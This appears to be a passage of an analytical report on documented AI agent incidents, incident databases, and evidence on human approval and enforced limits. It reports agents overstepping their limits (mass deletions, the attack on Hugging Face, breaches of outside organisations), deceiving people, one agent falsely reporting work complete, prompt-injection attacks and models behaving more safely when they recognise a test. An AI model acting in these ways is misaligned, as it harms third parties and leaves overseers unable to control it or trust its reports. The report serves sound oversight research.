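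AgentRisk, a small volunteer registry, lists an OpenClaw agent that sent someone $250,000 instead of $4. This entry warrants more caution because AI agents review the registry's submissions.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection by the data security company Cyera, lists 137 incidents in which an agent damaged a real system, lost money or acted in a user's name without permission. Deletion of data or code was the most common kind of damage and occurred in about half of the incidents (69 in the page's chart, 65 in its text).

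Hu and colleagues tested how OpenClaw responds to unclear requests, among other risks. They used 34 cases, 27 of them from existing safety benchmarks, and ran the agent on a real computer without a sandbox. The agent could run any command in a working folder and search the web. For tasks that needed an account, such as sending an email, it wrote the intended action to a file instead. An automated judge and human reviewers examined the full record of each run and agreed on all 34 cases.

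| What the cases tested | Share handled safely |
| --- | --- |
| Made-up facts and reliability | 100% |
| Waste, and harm to other people | 75% |
| Deceiving the user | 71% |
| Resistance to manipulation | 57% |
| Open-ended goals | 50% |
| Ambiguous instructions | 0% |
| All 34 cases | 58.9% |

In one ambiguous case, a user in a hurry asked the agent to delete the "large files" slowing down a folder. Some of these files were disposable, but others were important backups. In every ambiguous case, the agent filled in the missing details itself and took a drastic step, such as a broad deletion, without asking. When given the open-ended goal "protect the environment", it deleted some of the files in its working folder, perhaps because it took "environment" to mean its computing environment. When asked to help the user make money, it only gave advice.

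The 0% rate of safe results on ambiguous requests is based on only six cases, the only number consistent with the published percentages. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. The researchers also chose cases that were likely to cause trouble and tested only one model, MiniMax M2.1. So the 41% of cases that ended unsafely isn't an estimate of how often OpenClaw fails for its users, and another model might do much better or worse.

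The finding is still relevant to the practice, whose agent found two search results for Martin and guessed which one was meant. A request can seem clear to the person who writes it and prove ambiguous only when the agent checks the calendar.

### Agents that outsiders manipulate

Many reported cases of manipulation are weaknesses found before there was any confirmed victim. The anonymous *Incidents Index* starts with one from August 2024, in which a planted instruction could extract information from private channels through Slack's AI assistant. It also lists ClawHavoc, a campaign in January and February 2026 that spread malicious skills through OpenClaw's marketplace. ClawHavoc was an actual attack on users, but the number of malicious skills in a marketplace is not a measure of how many people they harmed.

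Hu and colleagues report that a configuration mistake on Moltbook, the social network for OpenClaw agents, exposed private messages, email addresses and large numbers of login credentials. The flaw also made it possible to take control of any agent on the platform, according to AgentRisk. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue* says security researchers found that installations of OpenClaw itself, then called Moltbot, could expose sensitive data to anyone who searched for them online. In both cases people had left systems unsecured, and the agents' access to their owners' accounts made the consequences worse.

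The most serious reported case involves espionage. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code into automating 80–90% of a spying campaign. The attackers were the agent's users, and they harmed the organisations they spied on, so an agent can harm a company that has never used one.

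The 57% figure from the audit of OpenClaw is weaker evidence about attacks by outsiders than it appears. In the case Hu and colleagues describe in detail, the user asks the agent to invent a bank delay to reassure a supplier, and the agent writes the message. An agent's willingness to help a dishonest user may not predict whether it would obey a command hidden in a stranger's email. Jin and colleagues describe how outsiders could reach OpenClaw, including through web pages, documents, chat messages and skills, but they don't count attacks.

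The Orca AI Incident Archive, an open database launched in September 2026, has more entries for manipulation than for agents that went out of control on their own. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports 45 records of commands planted in documents or web pages and 25 of runaway agents. The archive collects security incidents, so it is more likely to include an attack than an ordinary mistake such as a wrongly moved appointment. The difference therefore probably reflects its compilers' focus at least as much as agents' behavior.

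### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent exceeds its authority when it goes past a limit that appears in its instructions or its written reasoning. ITWeb reports several cases from 2026. Coding agents uploaded internal screenshots to GitHub, and OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms. In a separate OpenAI case, an agent was trying to get hold of a different team's work and posted a secret access key to GitHub in the process.

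METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the most careful collection of such cases, lists 44 incidents in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. It believes most of the public cases happened in real use. In 25 of the 44, the agent both overreached and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

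No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs in any of the 44 incidents, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. This is only somewhat reassuring, because incidents in which an agent erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents.

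Anthropic's published safety documents supplied 21 of the 24 public cases. The company may publish more than other developers, so this count doesn't show that its agents misbehave far more than theirs.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest documented incident took place during tests in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's agents had to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer, and that some of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they began leaving messages for one another and reached the internet. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among those 198.

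OpenAI asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

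Hugging Face suffered most of the outside damage OpenAI describes. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one, obtained some private data, and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. At Modal, another cloud company, an agent took over a customer's application. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

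The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. The investigators analysed the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

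This wasn't simply a misunderstanding, though. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against reaching its goal. The attack went ahead even though the model had noted the relevant limit.

For most statistical purposes, this was one incident with 700 participants, because the agents influenced one another's behaviour and so didn't act independently. The 700 were 58% of a group of 1,200 that included only agents that used the message board, so the percentage doesn't show how likely agents in general are to join an attack.

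The independent investigation covered only part of the incident. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did and why, mainly during one week, but not the extent of the damage or the effectiveness of the safeguards. The details of the damage therefore come from OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the incident is weaker evidence about the products people use, but that claim was also outside the scope of the independent investigation.

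The activity began well before July, with an agent leaving the first message on 12 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. According to the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki*, agents apparently linked to OpenAI also made thousands of edits to a German programming wiki in May and used it to coordinate. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) reports more than 18,000 messages. The wiki's operators and users were not involved in OpenAI's tests.

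### Tests at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Like Hugging Face, the organisations harmed had not agreed to take part in testing.

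Agents have also targeted government systems. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing 'tens of thousands' of security incidents* reports that agents broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that groups of agents targeted the sites of three US federal agencies. Digital Trends doesn't say whether the agents that broke into the Medicare portal reached anyone's records. The breach would be much more serious if they did.

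The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the number of runs as well as the number of incidents, which is less common. It gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and counted 19 unauthorised actions in the real world, in 10 of 122 runs. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes the worst of these, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

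Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. Given sampling error, the true rate for the same agents under the same conditions could be between about 4.5% and 14%. AISI gave the agents internet access and disabled some of the developers' safeguards to see the most they could do, so the figure can't be applied to a mail agent or any other ordinary product. AISI could still use it as a baseline if it repeats the test on next year's models.

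### Emergence's simulated worlds

Most tests last minutes or hours, while an owner might leave an agent running for months. Emergence's simulations, which Satya Nitta discussed in Mishra's interview, ran for days. The simulated worlds differed mainly in which model the agents used. The study reports simulated events such as arson, social collapse and what it calls self-termination.

Nitta concludes that short tests miss a class of risks, because small differences grow as agents use tools, store memories and respond to one another. That is plausible, and the notes that OpenClaw carries from one run to the next could have a similar effect. But if small differences grow that much, two worlds with the same model might also end up very different, which weakens his other conclusion that the choice of model had a profound effect. Emergence would have to run several worlds for each model to separate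 the model's effect from chance, and Nitta doesn't say in the interview how many it ran.

Emergence also sells a remedy for the problem it found. The simulations are a reason for longer tests, preferably run by a group with no financial interest in the results, but they don't measure how often agents in use cause harm.

### How serious the harm has been

Most of the documented harm consists of lost data, outages, leaked secrets and financial losses. Of the 354 records in the Orca archive, 127 involve confirmed damage, and the archive rates 45 as critical. The other records include research findings, newly discovered weaknesses and policy news, so the total is not a count of harmful incidents.

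Whether someone can undo the harm often matters more than how dramatic it looks. PocketOS recovered after losing everything in nine seconds, but nobody can make a leaked diagnosis private again. Cyera's chart includes 29 cases of "hidden corruption," where an agent damages data without anyone noticing at first. These could be worse than an obvious deletion, because the owner may overwrite the last good backup before finding the problem.

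People who agree on what happened at Hugging Face disagree about how serious it was. The damage was limited, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is much more alarmed. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* quotes her view that it "feels like it’s more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last. She bases her judgment on what the agents turned out to be able and willing to do, and a later group might hide its actions better.

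Her percentage is a personal impression that would be hard to test. Earlier in 2026, METR judged that agents had shown nothing close to the ability to keep a rogue deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down. The summer's events are a reason to revisit that judgment, though OpenAI stopped its agents once it understood what they were doing.

The lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't establish how large the risk is either. Suppose agents have been in wide use for two years without causing one. If each year carries the same independent risk, that record alone is compatible at 95% confidence with a yearly chance as high as 78%. No reasonable person thinks the chance is that high, but that judgment rests on what is known about agents' abilities and limits, not on the record. A record this short can't show that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, the level at which full autonomy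 stopped being worthwhile in the earlier hypothetical comparison of costs.

### Why the counts don't give a rate

By October 2026, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb. They include deleted files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. The number of individual cases is higher, since OpenAI's disclosure about uploaded images alone covers 53.

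Other catalogues have quite different totals. The research firm AIMultiple keeps one that goes back to 2016. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes another, kept by the security company Manifold, and Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* reports on a German platform that merges seven collections.

| Collection | Count | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vienna database, as reported by ITWeb | 30 since 2022 | Incidents with autonomous agents |
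| METR | 44 | Agents acting clearly against a user's intention, including in tests |
| Manifold, as reported by IT Brew | 59 from July 2025 to September 2026 | Publicly reported harmful actions the operator didn't intend |
| AIMultiple | 104 in 2025, 33 in 2026 to May | Safety failures, security exploits and exposed data |
| Orca archive, as reported by Mynavi News | 121 in 2025, 232 in 2026 to 22 September | Security incidents, research, weaknesses and policy |
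| ai-incidents.eu, as reported by Heute | 25,824 records | AI failures of every kind, with duplicates |

None of these totals gives the chance that a run will end in harm. Let N be the number of agent runs, p the share of runs that cause harm, and r the share of harmful runs that someone notices, reports and gets into the database. The expected count C is then

C = N × p × r

and only C is public. Take the 30 incidents in the Vienna database and assume, purely for illustration, that there were 10 million runs. If half of all harmful runs reached the database, about one run in 167,000 was harmful. If only one harmful run in a thousand reached it, the figure is about one in 333. The same count fits both, and the real N could easily be far larger than 10 million.

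Trends in incident counts don't show whether agents are becoming safer, because the number of runs and the share of incidents reported can also change. The Orca archive's monthly average in 2026 is about 2.6 times that of 2025. If agents ran five times as often in 2026 and people reported the same share of incidents, the risk per run would have fallen by almost half. AIMultiple's monthly average fell from 2025 to 2026, but its figures stop in May, before the summer's large incidents.

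Surveys of companies leave out the number of runs too. Cawley (2026), in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, reports a share of firms, and a firm that uses agents heavily has many chances for something to go wrong. If exactly half of firms had at least one such incident and every run carried the same independent risk, about one run in 145 would go wrong at 100 runs per firm, and about one in 14,400 at 10,000 runs per firm. Firms also decide for themselves what counts as "rogue", and some may include mistakes that others would blame on a badly written request.

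Incident counts also depend on how each database defines an incident. An engineer at Meta acted on an agent's bad advice, and a breach followed. ITPro treats this as human error, but another compiler might count it as an agent incident. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) covers several kinds of harm in one entry, while in other databases a single event can produce several entries. MIT says its tracker uses a language model to assign categories and severity to incidents from the AI Incident Database, so those ratings can contain errors.

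There are also signs that r is low. Digital Trends relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them undisclosed. Some of these are routine internal tests, so the number isn't comparable with the 30 incidents in the Vienna database. But if even 1% were of the kind the database records, it would be missing hundreds.

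### What reporting would settle the question

Developers could publish how many times their agents have been run. To be useful, the figure would have to be broken down by product, autonomy level, and whether the agent could send messages, delete data or spend money. OpenAI can presumably count runs of ChatGPT Agent, which it hosts. Nobody has a complete count for OpenClaw, since people run it on their own machines, but the companies that supply its models could estimate one from their traffic. If OpenAI had published the number of comparable runs alongside the 53 image uploads it reported, outsiders could have calculated a minimum rate for one kind of failure.

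Counting known incidents would still leave out harm that nobody noticed. A better method is to pick runs at random and examine their logs, as Hu and colleagues did for their 34 cases. But as with the practice's error-free messages, it takes a long record to establish a low rate. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless runs. People can't read that many logs, so software would have to screen them first. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, people would still have to check about 3,000, and any harm it missed would make the agents look safer than they are.

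Log reviews also can't detect every error. A log might show that the practice's agent moved an appointment but not that it moved the wrong one, which only Martin could report. An audit would therefore have to follow up some of the sampled runs with the people they affected. Because the logs contain private data, an outside auditor would also need either the owners' consent or a way to examine the runs without taking copies.

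Incident reports usually contain too little detail. Manifold found that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident. Only 24% of the cases came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. Without the version, nobody can tell whether an update has fixed the fault or whether another product shares it. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* shows what a fuller record could include: what the agent did and why, what it had access to, whether a safeguard held, and whether anyone was harmed.

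According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of serious cases to also examine whether agents deceived people or worked together, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. This could take weeks or months, so METR also accepts a quicker first investigation that establishes the basic facts. That seems sensible, because if incidents were counted only after their root causes were found, the count would always be out of date.

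Incident records should also include near misses. In AISI's test, the agent failed to compromise a software project only because a maintainer said no. A database that requires actual harm would omit this case, although the same behaviour could have caused a serious incident with a less careful maintainer. In October, three US agencies, including NIST, published a voluntary definition that could help. It covers significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight without an operator or attacker directing them. It would cover the AISI and Hugging Face cases but not manipulated agents, which need a separate category.

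Reports also have to handle incidents that involve many agents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises draft European guidelines for assuming one system and one event. A form based on that assumption would suit the PocketOS incident. For the Hugging Face incident, someone would have to choose between filing one report and filing 700, and the choice would change the year's total more than everything in the Vienna database. Recording the number of events, agents and victims separately would avoid this and show that one failure in July 2026 had spread through hundreds of agents.

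## Whether human approval and technical limits work in practice

Nobody knows how often unattended agents cause harm, but there is better evidence on how often a person or a technical limit stops a dangerous action an agent proposes. Most of this evidence concerns coding agents, and much of the data on real use comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent.

### How often people approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the figure at 93%.

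Users who approve nearly every request may still be reviewing them carefully. If 99 requests in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands, though users can also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different one.

Many users turn off approval requests for some or all commands. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, so even careful users had no chance to reject a harmful action before it ran.

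People also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work. That is plausible, but users can interrupt an agent only while they are present. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, so interruptions are a poor measure of how much danger they catch.

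The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and then fell somewhat. These figures predate the change of default and cover only interactive sessions, so they probably understate how long agents now run alone.

Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies build on its models. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%), although complex tasks leave more room for error. At the 0.8% rate, an agent that made 200 calls a night would take 1.6 irreversible actions a night on average.

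In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, makes most of the approval decisions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in newer versions start in auto mode on every plan. New users now have to opt in if they want to approve each command themselves.

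### How well reviewers catch dangerous actions

To justify the change, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each tester's coding session, the company running the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of them.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. But that doesn't explain why the share of dangerous commands they refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

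The testers would also have added little to the classifier. They caught six of the 116 commands it let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people did much better. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

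| How permission worked | Unrequested actions blocked | Average requests shown | Average time spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The participant approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The participant set standing rules (allow, ask or never) | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

In the second design, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. Even a filter that finds every doubtful action can therefore leave the user poorly protected.

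The standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything. Participants set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan can't tell why they approved more than the other groups did. Some participants in the rules group also joined later and were not randomly assigned, and the difference between the rules and model-review groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

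Participants may have wanted some of the actions they approved. When they had to approve every action, 88% agreed to a phone call to confirm a flight, but only 21% agreed to a public post about their trip. Participants reported a high sense of control in all three designs, so feeling in control seems a poor guide to how well a design protects users.

Yan's participants may have caught so much more than Anthropic's testers because they read plain descriptions that named the recipient or the amount, they saw at most 18 requests, and over a third of the actions were unrequested. In ordinary work, a dangerous action is much rarer and may look like all the others.

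### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough context to know what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project, it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate. In another, the project's settings make the same command delete the source code and its history. Someone who sees only the command can't tell these cases apart. Similarly, the owner of the practice couldn't judge a request to "move appointment 4471 to Friday at nine" without seeing Martin's message and both of his appointments.

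The reviewer also needs time. When Yan's participants approved every action, they spent about eight seconds on each, which is enough to read a sentence but not to check a script. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that users have to follow the agent's plan, tools and earlier steps while doing their own work. Agents produce this material faster than people can read it. Developers may then take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

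Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. A receptionist whose manager counts how many requests she clears has good reason to approve them. A refusal should also hold when the agent returns with a slightly different command, so that the reviewer doesn't have to refuse again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners handle permissions, recommends letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a product that learned from past approvals could loosen its limits just because users were tired.

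Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic, because they think using agents weakens the skills reviewers need. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has for the moments when it fails. The concern is reasonable, but much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it doesn't establish how quickly someone who supervises agents would lose these skills.

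### Reviewing everything or only what a filter flags

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a day, two of them dangerous. A reviewer who checks everything and catches 30% of the dangerous actions will miss, on average,

2 × (1 − 0.30) = 1.4

Now suppose a filter sends the reviewer only the actions it flags. It flags 90% of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer, who has fewer to read, catches 80% of those. The average number missed falls to

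2 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.56

This works only if the filter is reasonably good, because the reviewer sees only the actions it flags. If the filter flags a share f of the dangerous actions, the reviewer catches 0.80 × f of them. That is more than 30% only if f is above 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%.

The filter's benefit also depends on how many harmless actions it flags. If it flags 5% of the 198 harmless actions, the reviewer has about 12 requests to read and, with half an hour, can spend about two and a half minutes on each, compared with nine seconds when reading all 200. If it flags half of them, the reviewer has about 100 requests and may be no more careful than before. If the reviewer then catches only 30% of the harmful actions they read, an average of 1.46 harmful actions would be missed, slightly more than with no filter.

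The 80% figure may be optimistic, because Yan's participants refused only 54% of the unrequested actions that the model passed on. At that rate, the combination would miss about one dangerous action a day, and the filter would be worth using only if it flagged at least 56% of dangerous actions.

A filter could also block everything it flags without asking anyone. It would then miss only 0.2 dangerous actions a day, but it would block about ten harmless ones. Adding the reviewer would let most of those ten through, but also more dangerous actions. An owner who can tolerate some unfinished work might therefore be safer without the reviewer, if the filter does flag 90% of dangerous actions.

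### How well instructions work

Putting rules in an agent's prompt can prevent many violations. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated tasks with rules such as a maximum transfer or a ban on opening other people's records. Half of the requests were designed to produce a violation. An agent that hadn't received the rules carried out a forbidden action in over 98% of those cases. With the rules in its prompt, it did so in 13–15%, but it also refused about 9% of the harmless requests.

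Every violation in this test used a tool the agent was allowed to use, so a list of permitted tools would have stopped none of them. The limit has to check the details of each tool call, such as the amount or the owner of the record.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tried to compare an instruction directly with an enforced limit. Coding agents worked on small software projects, some of which contained a file of rules. In some runs a gate, a program with no AI model in it, blocked forbidden requests to a mock online service. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked all five. With no gate and an unrelated file as long as the rules file, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

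A mistake in Dhuri's script meant that the study almost never tested the rules file on these boundaries without the gate, so it can't show how well the file would have worked alone. One result hints that the file helped. In all five runs without it, one agent used an access token it had found, but in the runs with the file, the token never reached the service.

The file also unexpectedly worsened one agent's results. Its instructions were to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice, which the tasks hadn't asked for. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex, added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported the work complete although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests, so someone who relied on its summary wouldn't have noticed the failures.

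### How well enforced limits work

Fixed rules work best when software can check them against known facts. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested an agent in a simulated airline whose booking system would cancel any reservation, even when the written policy forbade it. Most of the agent's failures (78%) produced no error message. The researchers added four checks that read the booking records before allowing a change. With an older model, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the test confirmed the gain. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test.

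An enforced limit can therefore make an agent more useful if the action it blocks would have spoiled the task. Nearly all of the benefit came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another check was right only 5% of the time. If a check crashed, the system let the action through, so these limits weren't strict as defined earlier. To make them strict, a deployer would have to change that setting so that a crashed check blocks the action.

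In computer security, *SOCpilot* (2026) reports that fixed checks on AI-written plans for responding to attacks brought rule violations close to zero without reducing how much of the task the plans covered. This is roughly the expected result when software tests every plan against the rules that define a violation. The plans broke only rules about approval, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of violations.

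Rules about what a program may do on a computer are harder to enforce. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces them in the operating system. On a deliberately difficult test, the system detected 77.2% of violations, while three more common kinds of filter detected only 34–40%. The researchers left out rules that an operating system can't observe.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, checks what a command does before its changes become permanent. It runs each command in an isolated environment with no network access, records the effects, and gives the record to a model, which either keeps the changes or restores the earlier state. On one set of coding tasks, agents caused harm in 19.7% of cases with no approval, in 14.8–18.8% with approvers that read only text, and in 6.7% with Caper. Agents also safely completed fewer tasks with Caper (48.6%) than without approval (57.4%).

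Wu and colleagues also built pairs of tasks with the same request and command, one dangerous and one harmless. Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions when it didn't have the record of effects, and only 1.0% when it did. Automated reviewers seem to need context as much as people do. But Caper can't undo anything that leaves the computer, such as an email.

### False alarms and lost usefulness

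Some studies report both the dangerous cases a limit missed and the harmless ones it stopped. The table includes a separate guard model that Shang and colleagues trained to check each action, and *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor that checks whether agents follow the rules attached to their skills.

| Limit | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in the agent's prompt (Shang and colleagues) | 13–15% | about 9% |
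| Separate trained guard (Shang and colleagues) | about 8% | 6–7% |
| Auto mode's classifier on actions from real work (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Caper, with harm hidden inside tools (Wu and colleagues) | 7.8% of tasks ended in harm | 1.0% |
| Monitor for skills (*VIGIL*) | 3 of 72 | 8 of 80 |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because each was tested on different tasks. Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode, and it did badly on the hidden harms in their tests. But they ran it with other companies' models, so their result doesn't contradict the 89% in Anthropic's experiment.

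When dangerous actions are rare, most of the actions a classifier blocks can be harmless, even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. A classifier with Anthropic's rates would block about 40 harmless actions for every dangerous one it checked. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way. In an unattended run, however, Claude Code shuts down after three blocks in a row or 20 in total because there is nobody to ask, so the owner might find half the work undone in the morning.

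Narrow permissions can also block legitimate actions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that choose an agent's permissions for each task. One model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Another did so in 11% but granted more unnecessary access. The VIGIL study also tested a system that turned the rules into a narrow list of permitted actions. The system raised 47 false alarms, all for harmless actions missing from the list.

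How well an agent resists prompt injection depends much on the model itself. Anthropic commissioned a test in which outside evaluators ran 72 attacks ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and no reviewer, 19% of the attempts succeeded, and an automatic reviewer reduced this to about 6%. Against Anthropic's newest models, only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode and none did with it, so the extra layer could add little protection. The evaluators had developed the attacks against an older Anthropic model, so attacks designed for the newer models might succeed more often.

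Capable agents got past some technical limits in 2026, so a limit that works well against ordinary mistakes may not hold against every agent.

### When a model recognises a test

Tests can also make an agent look safer than it is. A test mailbox may contain 20 tidy messages and a customer called "Test User", while a real one has thousands of disorganized messages. A model trained on many similar exercises may have learned to act more carefully when it sees such cues, even without any intention to deceive.

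Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 1% of runs when it recognises a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises three-quarters of the tests, the evaluators will measure a rate of

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%

The model's rate in real use would be 5%, as long as it didn't mistake real work for a test. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 2% rate found in testing more precisely. Tests could also overstate the real rate, if training had made the model bolder in settings that look like exercises.

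Dhuri's study shows how easily an agent can come across signs that it is being tested. In three runs, an agent listed the programs running on the test machine, and the output revealed part of the experiment's set-up. Two of the five blocked attempts came from these runs, so the clues didn't always prevent bad behaviour, but three runs are far too few to measure the clues' effect.

An agent may follow instructions more closely in a test than in ordinary use. Strict technical limits avoid this problem because testers can check them without running the model. To test instructions more realistically, evaluators can build tests from real sessions and compare the results with a random sample of logs from ordinary use. If the agent breaks a rule much more often in the logs, the test was probably too easy to recognise or too unlike real work.

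### The comparison that would settle it

The closest thing to a field comparison comes from Anthropic, which looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also exclude sessions that the software didn't flag. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the 2.4% would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

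A convincing study would randomly assign businesses to three groups. In the first, an employee would approve every action the agent takes. In the second, the agent would act without approval but within enforced limits. The third would use both approval and limits. All three groups would use the same model for the same work and keep backups. The reviewers should be ordinary employees with other duties, and the study should last for months because attention fades.

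The researchers would measure confirmed harm, finished work and staff time. They would also have to ask the people affected about errors, since some don't appear in logs. Whoever judged the harm shouldn't know which group a case came from. The researchers should decide in advance how much extra harm, if any, would be acceptable in return for the staff time saved.

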